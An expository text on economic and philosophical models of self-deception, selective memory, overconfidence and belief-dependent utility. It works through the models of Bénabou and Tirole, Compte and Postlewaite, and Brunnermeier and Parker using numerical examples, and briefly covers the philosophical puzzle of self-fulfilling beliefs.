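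The result is sensitive to how much effort forgetting takes. Bénabou and Tirole also study a case in which reducing recall takes effort and complete forgetting is impossible. With their cost function and a β of 0.7, honesty becomes the only equilibrium in this example once the effort needed to cut the probability of recall from 1 to one half exceeds about 0.0005, which is about 0.6% of what an honest person expects to gain. With a β of 0.5, the limit is about 0.0035, or 7%. The model therefore best explains denial in people with moderately weak willpower when forgetting takes almost no effort.

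A naturally poor memory has the opposite effect. If the person would forget half of all bad news whatever she did, r could never exceed 0.57. With a β of 0.7, honesty requires an r of at least 0.64, so Self 0 would always choose to forget the rest as well. A poor memory makes her more inclined to deceive herself because it offers an innocent explanation for why she remembers no bad news.

### The price of distrust

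With a β of 0.7, the person is worse off on average in denial than under honesty or partial forgetting. Before she knows whether bad news will arrive, and again leaving out the common factor β, her average payoff is about 0.114 under honesty, 0.103 in the equilibrium with partial forgetting and 0.096 under denial.

When the news is bad, denial raises Self 0's payoff by 0.004. When there is no bad news, it lowers her payoff by 0.049. Her true chance of success is then 0.7, but she can't be sure she hasn't forgotten bad news, so she believes it is 0.46 and tries only tasks that take effort of up to 0.322 instead of 0.49. Bad news arrives 60% of the time, so on average she gains about 0.002 and loses about 0.020. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose courtiers dare not bring him bad news, or a child whose parents praise everything she does. Neither can enjoy real good news, because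 they would have heard the same thing anyway.

Self-deception increases motivation and risks overconfidence, but it also makes a person distrust good news. Self 0 ignores this third effect when she decides what to forget, because the bad news has already arrived and her decision can't affect the occasions without any. The distrust comes from her habit of forgetting, and she decides about only one memory at a time. A person who avoids feedback in advance considers both good and bad news, so she remains ignorant only if it helps her on average. A person who forgets bad news after receiving it may do so even if the habit hurts her on average.

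She can be trapped in denial in two ways. With a β of 0.7, honesty would last if she reached it, but she is stuck in the worse equilibrium. Self 1 always prefers to know more, and in this example Self 0 would also do better under honesty, so it seems plausible that the two would coordinate. Bénabou and Tirole are agnostic about whether they would. A friend or therapist might help by showing her that a better habit is possible. With a β of 0.5, honesty can't last by itself. She would get 0.094 by always facing the truth and 0.079 in denial, but she would want to forget bad news each time it came. She needs something that makes forgetting harder, such as notes like Darwin's or a friend who keeps bringing up what she would rather not discuss.

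### When denial pays

Because costs vary evenly in this example, denial lowers her average payoff by about 15% whatever her β. Someone who forgets all bad news knows exactly as much as someone who never heard any, so denial, like ignorance, always does harm when costs vary evenly and can help only if demanding tasks are rare.

Bénabou and Tirole summarise this by saying that looking on the bright side can help when tasks are very difficult and willpower is not that strong. "Very difficult" can mislead, because their proof requires the hardest tasks to be uncommon. Denial helps with tasks hard enough that someone who remembers bad news would shirk them, but not so hard that someone without self-doubt would shirk them too.

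For example, suppose that β is 0.7, the chances of success are the same as before, and every task costs either 0.25 or 0.48. After bad news, the easier task is still worth trying and the harder one isn't. Someone who remembers the news tries neither. Someone in denial tries the easier task whatever has happened, which gains her 0.05 each time she would otherwise have skipped it. But she never tries the harder task, which would have been worth 0.22 to her when there was no bad news. The table gives her average payoffs and shows whether honesty is an equilibrium, as denial always is.

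| Share of tasks that cost 0.25 | Payoff under honesty | Payoff under denial | Can honesty last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.134 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 77% | 0.159 | 0.162 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.171 | 0.189 | No |

In this example, honesty and denial are both equilibria if fewer than about 78% of tasks are easy, and denial is the better of the two only if more than about 75% are. So a person who could choose between the two habits would nearly always do better to choose honesty. Above about 78%, where denial is clearly better, it is the only equilibrium.

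A person can also be too honest with herself. If forgetting is hard, honesty may be the only equilibrium even though she would be better off if she could repress bad news more easily. Psychologists disagree about whether "positive illusions" are good for people, and in the model each side is right in some circumstances. How common those circumstances are depends on how hard people's tasks are and how often they face each kind, which the model doesn't determine.

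### Most people can overrate themselves

Suppose 100 people play this game, each with her own news, and each remembers bad news with a probability of 0.1, as they would with a β of 0.5 and a small cost of forgetting. Of the 100, 40 receive no bad news and 60 do. Of these 60, 6 remember it and 54 forget it. The 94 people who don't remember any bad news all put their chance of success at 0.47.

| Group | Share | True chance | Belief | Error |
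|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot bad news | 54% | 0.3 | 0.47 | +0.17 |
| Had no bad news | 40% | 0.7 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Remember bad news | 6% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

More than half of these people overrate themselves. The average true chance is 0.46, so 94% also think they are better than average, although only 40% are. The average error is still zero, because 54% overrate their chance by 0.17 and 40% underrate theirs by 0.23. Bayes' rule requires this balance, which limits how large the errors can be on each side but allows a majority to overrate themselves a little if a minority underrate themselves by more.

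Only able people underrate themselves, because they suspect that they have forgotten bad news. The few who remember their bad news judge themselves accurately and try the least. Bénabou and Tirole compare these few with the depressed people in some psychological experiments, who judged themselves more realistically than others did.

In one survey, 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. The example produces the same share, but these people's belief is 0.47, when the average is 0.46. We therefore learn little about how much people overrate themselves by counting those who think they are above average.

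### Is this overconfidence at all?

One could object that the model was supposed to explain overconfidence, but these people aren't overconfident on average. They are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the tasks attempted by those who say 0.47, 47% succeed. The 54 people who have forgotten their bad news have drawn the correct conclusion from what they now remember, and are overconfident only relative to what they once knew.

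Most people rate themselves above average, but in the model this can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly, so the finding doesn't show that anyone reasons badly. Benoît and Dubra argued in 2011 that subjects in such studies might be drawing on private information from earlier experience. Bénabou accepts that this could account for some of the findings, but says that more recent tests, which rule it out, still find overconfidence. If that's right, the version of the model with fully self-aware people can't fully explain the evidence, because it doesn't allow overconfidence on average.

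Self-deception can have consequences even when people's errors average to zero. Bénabou and Tirole argue that it changes a population's total effort, output and welfare because none of these is linear in people's beliefs. That is true in general, but not for effort in the example with evenly spread costs. With a β of 0.7, people attempt 32.2% of tasks whether they are all honest or all in denial. But denial lowers the share of all tasks that succeed from 17.5% to 14.8%, because the less able try more often and the able try less often.

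The same balance limits what people can gain if they simply enjoy thinking well of themselves. Suppose their pleasure rises in proportion to their belief. Under complete denial, everyone believes 0.46, whereas without denial the 60% with bad news would believe 0.3 and the other 40% would believe 0.7. The first group's gain in pleasure, 0.6 × 0.16, equals the second group's loss, 0.4 × 0.24. Self-aware people therefore get no extra pleasure on average and make worse decisions. Bénabou notes that this result depends on pleasure being proportional to belief. If a low opinion of oneself hurts more than an equally high one pleases, vagueness has some value.

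### People who only partly know themselves

Bénabou and Tirole reply to the objection by letting people be less than fully aware of what they forget. Let α measure self-awareness, from 0 for someone who takes her memory at face value to 1 for someone who makes the full correction. The reliability that she assigns to her memory becomes

r = q/(q + α(1 − q)(1 − λ)).

In the original example, with a β of 0.7 and complete denial, everyone believes the true average, 0.46, if α is 1. If α is 0.5, r is 0.57 and everyone believes about 0.53, so the population overrates itself by about 0.07 on average. This is overconfidence in the ordinary sense, and it would show up as poor calibration.

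Honesty remains an equilibrium in this case and is still better than denial, with an average payoff of 0.114 against 0.102. Denial does less harm than when people are fully self-aware, because those without bad news doubt themselves less. Bénabou and Tirole say that their results about multiple equilibria and welfare hold as long as self-awareness is above a critical level, which is about 0.37 in this example.

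Below it, denial disappears. A very naive Self 1 who had forgotten her bad news would believe more than 0.557 and take on too many bad tasks, so Self 0 would rather tell her the truth. A completely naive person deceives herself only if her β is below 0.6. She then benefits from it, since she never doubts her good news. With a β of 0.5, she would get 0.100 in denial, compared with 0.094 if she were honest. She would also be very overconfident, since everyone like her would believe 0.7 when the true average is 0.46.

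A model of completely naive people can therefore explain overconfidence, but not why self-deception is hard or why people get stuck in harmful forms of it. In *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), naivety strengthens the main results but isn't necessary for them. It adds overconfidence on average, which the fully rational version can't produce.

How aware people are of their own memory biases is an empirical question. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, cite studies in which people were partly or completely unaware of them. Their main results also apply to someone who knows that she sometimes forgets but doesn't realise that her forgetting is selective. She would attribute an absence of bad memories to ordinary forgetting. If most people are like this, the zero-average-error constraint is no obstacle to the theory, but self-traps and distrust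 of good news should be less common than the fully rational version suggests.

More feedback may not correct the error. Gottlieb's *Will You Never Learn?* extends the model to a person who receives a series of signals and can choose how to interpret each one. She tends to read new information as support for what she already believes, and gives too much weight to what she learned first. Bénabou and Tirole cite a related result of Gottlieb's that the failure to learn from bad news persists even when feedback arrives in every period without end.

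## Confidence that improves performance

The person in Compte and Postlewaite's model also holds a mistaken opinion of himself that endless feedback doesn't correct. But he has no trouble with willpower, and tries exactly those tasks he believes are worth the cost. A high opinion of himself helps him by making him better at them. Someone afraid of failing in front of an audience, for example, may tremble and breathe badly, which makes failure more likely. Compte and Postlewaite use "confidence" broadly to mean a feeling of assurance and a lack of anxiety, and cite psychological experiments on stress and mood to support its link with performance.

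### From memory to performance

Let ρ0 be the lawyer's chance of winning a case when he is completely confident, and let κ, a number between 0 and 1, measure his confidence. His true chance of winning is κ times ρ0. Confidence depends on his perception, φ, which is the share of successes among the cases he remembers. If he remembers s wins and f losses, φ is s/(s + f). Confidence rises with φ and equals 1 when he remembers only wins, so

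ρ(φ) = κ(φ)ρ0.

Compte and Postlewaite assume that a lawyer can't consciously control everything a good performance requires, and that his state of mind affects the part he doesn't control. They don't model what he does wrong when he is nervous.

Suppose that ρ0 is 0.6 and κ is 0.5 + 0.5φ. One way to picture this, adapted from an example of theirs, is that a single remembered case comes to mind at random just before each trial. If it was a win, he performs at his best and has a chance of 0.6. If it was a loss, his chance falls by half, to 0.3. On average his chance is then

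ρ(φ) = 0.6φ + 0.3(1 − φ) = 0.3 + 0.3φ.

He doesn't remember every loss. When he loses, he sometimes blames unusual circumstances, for example an all-white jury and a defendant from a minority group, and leaves the case out of his record. He does this with probability γ, the perception bias, and he always counts his wins. If he wins 50 cases out of 100 and dismisses half of his losses, he remembers 50 wins and 25 losses, a success rate of two thirds. In general, over many cases, a true success rate of ρ becomes a remembered rate of

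φ = ρ/(ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)).

When he decides whether to take a new case, he relies on his belief, p, about his chance of winning it. With a short record, p may depend on his first impressions or on a rule of thumb. Compte and Postlewaite require p to approach φ as the record grows. He judges the odds by the examples that come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and doesn't realize that his losses come to mind too rarely. In Bénabou and Tirole's notation, his self-awareness, α, is 0.

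### Where the record settles

Each case changes his remembered success rate, which changes his chance of winning the next one. Suppose he records every loss but starts with a remembered rate of 0.9. His true chance is then 0.57, so new cases pull the remembered rate down. By the time it reaches 0.57, his true chance is 0.47, so the remembered rate keeps falling. It settles where it equals the true chance, at φ = 0.3 + 0.3φ, so φ = 3/7, or about 0.43. If he had started at 0.1, with a true chance of 0.33, his remembered rate would have climbed to the same point.

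A lawyer who dismisses some of his losses ends up with a higher remembered success rate. With γ at one half, the rate settles at two thirds. That confidence gives him a true chance of winning of 0.5, and someone who wins half his cases and forgets half his losses remembers winning two thirds of them. The next table shows where the remembered rate settles for other values of γ. Costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and p equals φ once the rate has settled, so his average earnings are ρφ − φ²/2.

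| Share of losses dismissed (γ) | Perception and belief (φ = p) | True chance (ρ) | Average earnings | What he expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 63% | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.1125 | 0.281 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.111 | 0.344 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.106 | 0.435 |

The lawyer earns the most when he forgets about 63% of his losses. Out of every 100 cases, he then wins 52.5, loses 47.5 and forgets 30 of the losses. He is badly overconfident, since he believes he has a 75% chance of winning, and he earns well under half of what he expects. He still earns 22% more than a lawyer with an accurate memory, who wins only 43% of his cases because he remembers losing so many.

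### Why some bias always helps

Compte and Postlewaite prove that if confidence improves performance at all, some amount of bias raises long-run earnings above what an unbiased person gets. The proof uses the asymmetry between first-order gains and second-order losses. A slight increase in φ changes earnings at the rate

ρ′(φ)φ + (ρ(φ) − φ),

where ρ′(φ) is the increase in the true chance for each unit of φ. The first part is the improvement in performance, multiplied by the share of cases he takes. The second is the value of the extra case he now accepts, one that costs exactly φ and wins with probability ρ(φ). For a lawyer with an accurate memory, ρ(φ) equals φ and the extra case is worth nothing either way. Only the improvement remains, and it is positive. If costs aren't evenly spread, the argument still works, with the improvement multiplied by whatever share of cases costs less than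 φ.

In the example, ρ′ is 0.3 and the accurate lawyer takes 43% of cases, so earnings rise by about 0.0013 when φ rises by 0.01. The bias also reinforces itself. If the lawyer starts dismissing one loss in a hundred, his remembered success rate rises by about 0.0024 from the missing losses alone. He then performs slightly better, wins more often and remembers those wins too, which brings the total increase to about 0.0035.

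Compte and Postlewaite split the gain from a larger bias according to what each case costs, including for the lawyer who has gone from 0.43 to 0.75.

| Cost of the case | What optimism changes | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.43 | He would have taken it anyway, and now wins more often | +0.041 |
| 0.43 to 0.525 | Worth taking only because he now performs better | +0.005 |
| 0.525 to 0.75 | Not worth taking, but he takes it | −0.025 |

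Most of the benefit comes from cases he would have taken even without optimism, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model confidence is useful only when it changes the decision.

In this example any amount of optimism is better than accuracy, and even a lawyer who remembered almost no losses would earn about 0.1. This is because the example makes the strong assumption that nervousness can halve his ability. Suppose instead that it can reduce his ability by only a tenth, so κ is 0.9 + 0.1φ. An accurate lawyer then has a chance of 0.574 and earns 0.165. The best perception is 0.614, which he reaches by dismissing about 14% of his losses. The proposition guarantees a gain but doesn't specify its size, and here it is only 0.4% of his earnings. If he dismisses more than about 27% of his losses, he earns less than an accurate lawyer, and if he forgets them all, he again earns 0.1.

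The proposition also applies only to the long run, once the record has settled. Before then, the lawyer's belief may be far from the truth, so a further error can do more harm. If he starts out too pessimistic, he turns down cases he should take, and forgetting losses may help him recover sooner. If he starts out too optimistic, the same habit prolongs his bad decisions. Compte and Postlewaite conclude that forgetting losses could help or hurt during the transition, and that their result still holds if the person cares about the future nearly as much as the present. The length of the transition also matters, and the pessimist's could be long, because a lawyer who puts his chance of success at 0.2 takes only one case in five and so learns little each year.

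### Remembering well and deciding well

The lawyer's remembered success rate enters this model both as a perception, φ, and as a belief, p. The perception calms him and improves his performance, which accounts for all of the benefit. All of the harm comes from his using the belief to decide which cases to take. If he could keep the memory of winning 75% of his cases but use his true chance of 0.525 when deciding, he would earn 0.525²/2, or 0.138, instead of 0.1125. If he could do this with any memory, he would want to forget every loss. His chance would then be 0.6, and he would earn 0.18 by taking cases that cost up to 0.6.

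Compte and Postlewaite consider a lawyer who tries to be confident without being overconfident. He knows that he remembers his record as better than it was, so he lowers his forecast to compensate. Suppose he always takes off 30%. If he remembers a success rate of 0.75, he bases his decisions on 0.525, which is his true chance of success. But he would still gain by forgetting more losses, because this would raise his chance of success, while a slight overestimate would barely worsen his decisions. If he forgot nearly all of them, his chance would be close to 0.6, he would base his decisions on 0.7, and he would earn about 0.175. He would then be overconfident despite the correction. The same argument applies to any fixed correction, provided he can still become more biased.

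Compte and Postlewaite also doubt that a person can correct his forecast without disturbing his memory. A lawyer who asks himself whether he is really that good may start to recall losses he had forgotten and then perform worse. Suppose that his confidence depends equally on what he remembers and what he believes, so that κ is 0.5 + 0.25φ + 0.25p, and that he still remembers a success rate of 0.75.

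| How far he corrects | Belief (p) | True chance (ρ) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.1125 |
| Partly | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.122 |
| Until his belief is accurate | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.118 |

Compte and Postlewaite prove that if a person's performance suffers when he corrects for his bias, the best correction always leaves him somewhat overconfident. They conclude that a person can be quite aware of his bias and still be overconfident, as long as he underestimates how large it is. This is a much weaker requirement than their initial assumption that he is completely unaware of it.

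How closely perception and belief are linked is an open question. Compte and Postlewaite observe that a person would be better off if he could hold two somewhat contradictory views of himself at once. A tennis player, for example, might feel unbeatable on court and still refuse to bet on the match. If many people can do this, the model explains why they remember their successes fondly but not why they take on too much.

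### Setting the watch ahead

People who set their watches ahead to avoid being late are trying to fool themselves in a similar way. The trick may work once or twice, but then they remember that the watch is fast and allow for it. Compte and Postlewaite raise this example as an objection to their own model, and give two reasons why it doesn't apply. People who set their watches ahead decide to fool themselves, whereas the lawyer never chooses to forget anything. They also get constant, precise feedback, because they see other clocks all day.

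The objection has more force for some activities than for others. An academic whose talk meets with silence can decide that the audience was tired, and can count the talk as a success if one listener later calls it stimulating. A student can blame a poor grade on the marker. A lawyer, though, wins or loses, and could work out his success rate from a list of verdicts. The lawyer in the model can remain deceived only because he decides which losses count. He could also read too much into his wins. After winning a quiet case, he might tell himself that his arguments were good enough to have worked in front of a crowd of reporters, although a crowd makes him nervous.

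Compte and Postlewaite suggest that teams make self-deception easier, because each member can blame the others for a failure. If confidence improves performance, they add, it may help to design activities with ambiguous results, though people then lose reliable feedback. In the example, losing that feedback leads the lawyer to waste 0.025 on cases he shouldn't have taken.

The claim that nobody chooses the bias is the weaker part of the reply. Compte and Postlewaite say that the bias is subconscious, and that it is reasonable to expect people's explanations of their failures to adjust until they produce some bias, since that makes people better off. But they don't model any process that would do the adjusting. Their proposition is that some bias would be good for a person, and it takes a further argument about learning or evolution to conclude that people have it. When the gain is as small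 as 0.4% of earnings, such a process would favor the bias only weakly.

Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias would still benefit the lawyer if his confidence depended on his last few remembered cases instead of his whole record, or if his memory turned losses into wins instead of dropping them. They also show that the same bias helps a weak-willed person whose performance doesn't depend on confidence, which is a version of Bénabou and Tirole's case.

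### When several beliefs are accurate

There has been only one accurate belief so far because Compte and Postlewaite assume that ρ′ is always less than 1, meaning that raising the remembered success rate by one point raises the true chance of success by less than a point. Without that assumption there can be several accurate beliefs, and the lawyer's history determines which one he ends up with.

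Suppose that a lawyer who remembers winning 30% of his cases or fewer is so anxious that he has a chance of only 0.2. If he remembers winning at least 70%, he is calm and has a chance of 0.8. In between, his chance rises steadily, by 1.5 points for each point of φ. Even if he records every loss, there are now three places where his memory agrees with the facts:

| Accurate belief | Average earnings | If his record drifts slightly away |
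|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | It returns to 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | It moves on to 0.2 or 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | It returns to 0.8 |

At 0.5 the balance is unstable. If a few lucky wins raise his remembered rate to 0.52, his true chance becomes 0.53, which raises the record further, until it reaches 0.8. A few unlucky losses would send him down to 0.2 in the same way. Two lawyers with identical ability and accurate memories can therefore end up with very different success rates because of how their first cases went. Neither is overconfident or underconfident, since each forecasts his own chances correctly.

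The lawyer who is stuck at 0.2 can escape with a large bias but not with a small one. If he dismisses a tenth of his losses, his remembered success rate rises only to about 0.22, and he is still too anxious to perform any better. If he dismisses more than about 42%, his remembered rate rises past 0.3 and his performance begins to improve. Each improvement raises his remembered rate further, and the low point disappears. With 45% dismissed, he ends up believing his chance of success is 0.88 when it is really 0.8, and he earns 0.317. If he then started recording every loss again, his record would settle at 0.8. So he needs the false belief only until he escapes, and can then keep nearly all of the gain with an accurate one.

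In the general case, which Compte and Postlewaite treat in their appendix, more bias always raises the remembered success rate, both because the person forgets more failures and because he then performs better. If his record would otherwise have settled at an unstable point, a slightly larger bias will move it to a higher point.

### James's climber and Greaves's Leap

Philosophers have long discussed beliefs that help make themselves true. In *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, William James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape his position only by making a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is hopeful and confident, his feet will be steady and he may well get across. If he is afraid, or thinks it wrong to act on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump in despair and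 fall.

In Compte and Postlewaite's model, the main drawback of overconfidence is that it can lead someone to take on a task he should have refused. James's climber doesn't face this risk, because he has to jump whatever he believes. If the lawyer had to take every case, he too would do best to forget all his losses. The climber also has no record to remember or distort. Compte and Postlewaite assume that someone without a record starts out fully confident, and add that their results don't depend on this. If only one level of confidence would prove accurate, the starting point makes no difference in the long run. For someone like the anxious lawyer, it could determine the outcome. It could also matter for the climber, because he jumps only once.

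In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a purer case, which she called Leap. A man is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success will exactly equal his confidence. If his confidence is 0.9, his chance is 0.9. In the model's terms, ρ(φ) equals φ everywhere, so every belief is accurate once he holds it. What should he believe?

His evidence doesn't answer the question. Marxen (2021), in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, points out that it doesn't favour any particular degree of confidence, because all the man knows is that his confidence will match his chance. One might try to break the tie by telling him to adopt whichever belief he can expect to be most accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If he believes x and his chance is x, the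 expected gap is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

His expected penalty is 0.25 if he believes 0.5, 0.09 if he believes 0.9, and 0 if he is certain either way. He therefore does best under the rule by being certain, but certainty that he will fall scores as well as certainty that he will get across. His wish to live is an excellent reason to prefer the second, but it isn't evidence about the jump.

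Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reject the idea of choosing beliefs for their effects. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the notes don't match the basket, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the notes, and are good to the extent that they fit the world. A belief that causes itself to be true is accurate, but it is no better for having brought the facts into line. So a jumper who already puts his chance at 0.9 will judge 0.9 the best estimate, one who already puts it at 0.2 will judge 0.2 the best, and neither has a reason based on accuracy to switch.

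Marxen objects that this conflicts with the view that rational beliefs are a means to accuracy, since a person pursuing something should consider how his own actions affect it. Someone who wants to own a valuable car should remember that a new one loses value as soon as he buys it. But Marxen doesn't recommend self-fulfilling beliefs. In his example, Sony is a student who must do unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. If Sony becomes very pessimistic, he won't prepare and will do badly. Otherwise he will prepare and do fine. He has been in this position many times and has avoided the pessimism half the time. Marxen thinks it is clearly rational for Sony to put his chance of doing badly at 0.5. Yet if Sony were certain of doing badly, he would almost certainly be right, so under a rule of adopting the belief with the best expected accuracy, he should despair. Marxen concludes that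 the mistake is to treat accuracy as a goal for beliefs to bring about.

Sony's evidence can settle the matter because he has a history of how his moods turn out. Greaves's jumper has no such history, and the anxious lawyer is somewhere in between. The lawyer's record supports a belief of 0.2, but he built it while anxious, so it is weak evidence of how he would do if he were calm. If he knew how his confidence affected his performance, he would also know that a belief of 0.8 would be just as accurate once he held it.

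Some philosophers have used cases like Leap to argue that the same evidence can make more than one belief rational. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* (2021) replies that rational belief is a matter of tracking truths that don't depend on one's own mind, so its rules don't apply when believing something makes it true. On this view, the jumper breaks no rule of evidence by being confident, and neither would the lawyer who moved from 0.2 to 0.8. But the lawyer who believes his chance is 0.75 when it is 0.525 is wrong, however much he gains from the mistake, because his confidence has improved his chances by less than he thinks.

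## Optimism enjoyed for its own sake

Someone holding a lottery ticket may enjoy the week before the draw more if she expects to win. Her hope can't improve her odds, whereas confidence helps a lawyer win cases and a climber land his jump. Brunnermeier and Parker base their model on this pleasure. The person in the model has no trouble with willpower and performs no better when she is confident, yet the belief that serves her best is still too optimistic.

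Like Bentham and Hume, the nineteenth-century economist Jevons took anticipation seriously. According to Caplin and Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* (2019), he thought that people act only to maximise their present happiness and care about the future because thinking about it affects how they feel now. In 1987 George Loewenstein used this idea to explain why someone might bring forward an unpleasant experience to shorten the dread, or put off a pleasant one to savour it for longer. In 2001 Caplin and Leahy similarly modelled anxiety, suspense, hope and fear. Economists call this belief-dependent utility, because a person's well-being depends on what she believes as well as on what happens to her.

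Anyone with such feelings has a reason to hold comforting beliefs. In Akerlof and Dickens's 1982 model, a worker considers a job in a dangerous industry, knowing that once she has it she may play down the risk of an accident. That would make her less afraid, but she may then go without safety equipment. She uses the true probabilities to weigh the benefit of feeling calmer against the harm from bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker turn this trade-off into a general theory of belief.

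### Beliefs that are best over a lifetime

Brunnermeier and Parker use "felicity" for a person's happiness at a given date. It includes the pleasure of what she consumes at that date, her memories of past pleasures and her anticipation of future ones. At each date she does whatever maximises her felicity, given what she believes. Her beliefs are the ones that make her felicity as high as possible on average over her life:

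W = E[(Ê₁U + Ê₂U + … + Ê_T U)/T].

Here U is her lifetime utility, T is the number of dates, and Ê₁ is her own expectation at date 1, with the same notation for later dates. The E outside the brackets uses the true probabilities, because they govern what happens to her whatever she believes. The beliefs that maximise W are her optimal expectations.

These beliefs must be probabilities, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. Her beliefs about successive events must fit together, so that she learns from evidence by Bayes' rule. She also can't believe in something impossible. Without a ticket, for example, she can't expect to win a lottery, though with one she may feel sure that her number will come up. She may, however, rule out something that could happen.

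Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process that forms beliefs in their model as hard-wired and subconscious. They suggest that people start with a rosy view, such as "This paper will be easy to write", and question it only when a mistake would have serious consequences. A person doesn't know that her beliefs are biased, so she can't work out the truth by allowing for the bias.

### How much optimism is best

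In the example task, suppose a person decides today whether to try, and both the cost and the prize fall tomorrow. Let w be the weight on anticipation and 1 − w the weight on what actually happens. She tries whenever p ≥ c, so she looks forward to p²/2 on average and receives ρp − p²/2. Her well-being is

w × p²/2 + (1 − w) × (ρp − p²/2).

If p rises slightly, anticipation grows at the rate wp, because each of the tasks she plans to try now looks a little better. Her real earnings change at the rate (1 − w)(ρ − p), because she takes on an extra task that costs p and succeeds with probability ρ. At the best belief, the gain and the loss are equal:

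wp = (1 − w)(p − ρ), which gives p = (1 − w)ρ/(1 − 2w).

If the formula gives more than 1, the best belief is 1. Brunnermeier and Parker's general condition has the same form. At the best belief, moving a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one must add as much utility through anticipation as it loses through worse choices. For an accurate person, p equals ρ, so a little optimism loses almost nothing through worse choices, while the gain in anticipation is first-order.

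| Weight on anticipation (w) | Best belief (true chance 0.5) | What she looks forward to | What she earns | Well-being | Well-being if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.563 | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

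In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic formula, a memory counts as much as the experience itself. So if she doesn't discount for delay, w is the share of her dates that pass before she learns the result. If she looks forward to the prize for one date, then spends four enjoying and remembering it, w is 0.2. Their investment problem has only two dates, one for anticipation and one for the outcome, so w is 0.5.

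### Why this optimism is no motivator

The optimist in the table tries more tasks than an accurate person, but she gains nothing from the extra attempts, which are the downside of her pleasant expectations. Brunnermeier and Parker stress that their basic model contains no incentive to distort beliefs in order to change actions, and that any change in actions lowers well-being. An accurate person already chooses the actions that maximise W, because her felicity and W are the same when her beliefs are accurate.

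If she could, she would keep the optimism and drop the extra attempts. Suppose she felt certain of success but tried only the tasks that cost up to 0.5. She would look forward to 0.375 per occasion and still earn 0.125. Brunnermeier and Parker rule this out, so nobody in their model can enjoy the thought of being rich tomorrow while saving as if she won't be.

There is one exception, when memories of past pleasure or pain fade. Suppose the effort falls today and the prize tomorrow, and tomorrow she feels today's effort at only 60% of its original strength. Over the two dates the effort counts 1.6 times, but the prize counts twice, once when she anticipates it and once when she receives it. Averaged over her life, a task is worth trying if 1.6c is less than 2ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, tasks that cost up to 0.625 are worthwhile. But today she weighs effort and prize equally, so with an accurate belief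 she tries only tasks that cost up to 0.5. If she believed ρ was 0.625, she would try all the worthwhile tasks. The person with a β of 0.8 in Bénabou and Tirole's model needed the same belief.

So optimism can motivate people when memories fade. It can also do harm when the pleasure comes before the unpleasant consequences. Today's treat then counts 1.6 times and the consequences twice, and some pessimism would help her resist. The case for optimism still holds in Brunnermeier and Parker's model of saving, where they show that people are too optimistic however fast their memories fade.

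### What stops people believing anything they like

If anticipation and outcome have equal weight, a person facing the example task does best to be certain of success for any true chance ρ above zero. The p²/2 she looks forward to cancels the p²/2 in costs, leaving well-being of ρp/2, which rises with p. This is hard to believe as a description of how anyone's mind works, because even someone with a true chance of 0.01 would do best to be certain. She would look forward to 0.5 on every occasion and lose 0.49, for an average of 0.005, compared with 0.00005 if she were accurate.

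The example is extreme because only the harm from bad decisions restrains optimism in the basic model, and here that harm is limited. But an investor who thought a risky asset couldn't lose would put as much into it as she could, and a bad outcome would leave her with nothing. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the best beliefs always leave an investor some doubt. When there is nothing to decide, the basic model doesn't restrain optimism at all, so the woman with the lottery ticket should be certain that she will win.

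Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that beliefs have no direct relation to reality in the basic version of their model. They suggest adding a penalty for large distortions, or letting people choose only among simple views of the world, such as views that misjudge only their own ability. They also conjecture that someone who faces the same problem repeatedly will judge it better, because her errors could add up to a large loss. Repetition has no such effect in the example task, because it multiplies the pleasant expectations as much as the losses.

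Any prediction of how optimistic people should be therefore depends heavily on w, which nobody observes directly, and on how badly mistakes can turn out.

### Investors, gamblers and savers

Brunnermeier and Parker apply the theory to an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset pays more on average, she either holds more of it than an investor with accurate beliefs would or bets against it. If it pays the same on average and has more than two possible outcomes, an investor with accurate beliefs would avoid it, but she buys it or bets against it because a bet gives her something to look forward to.

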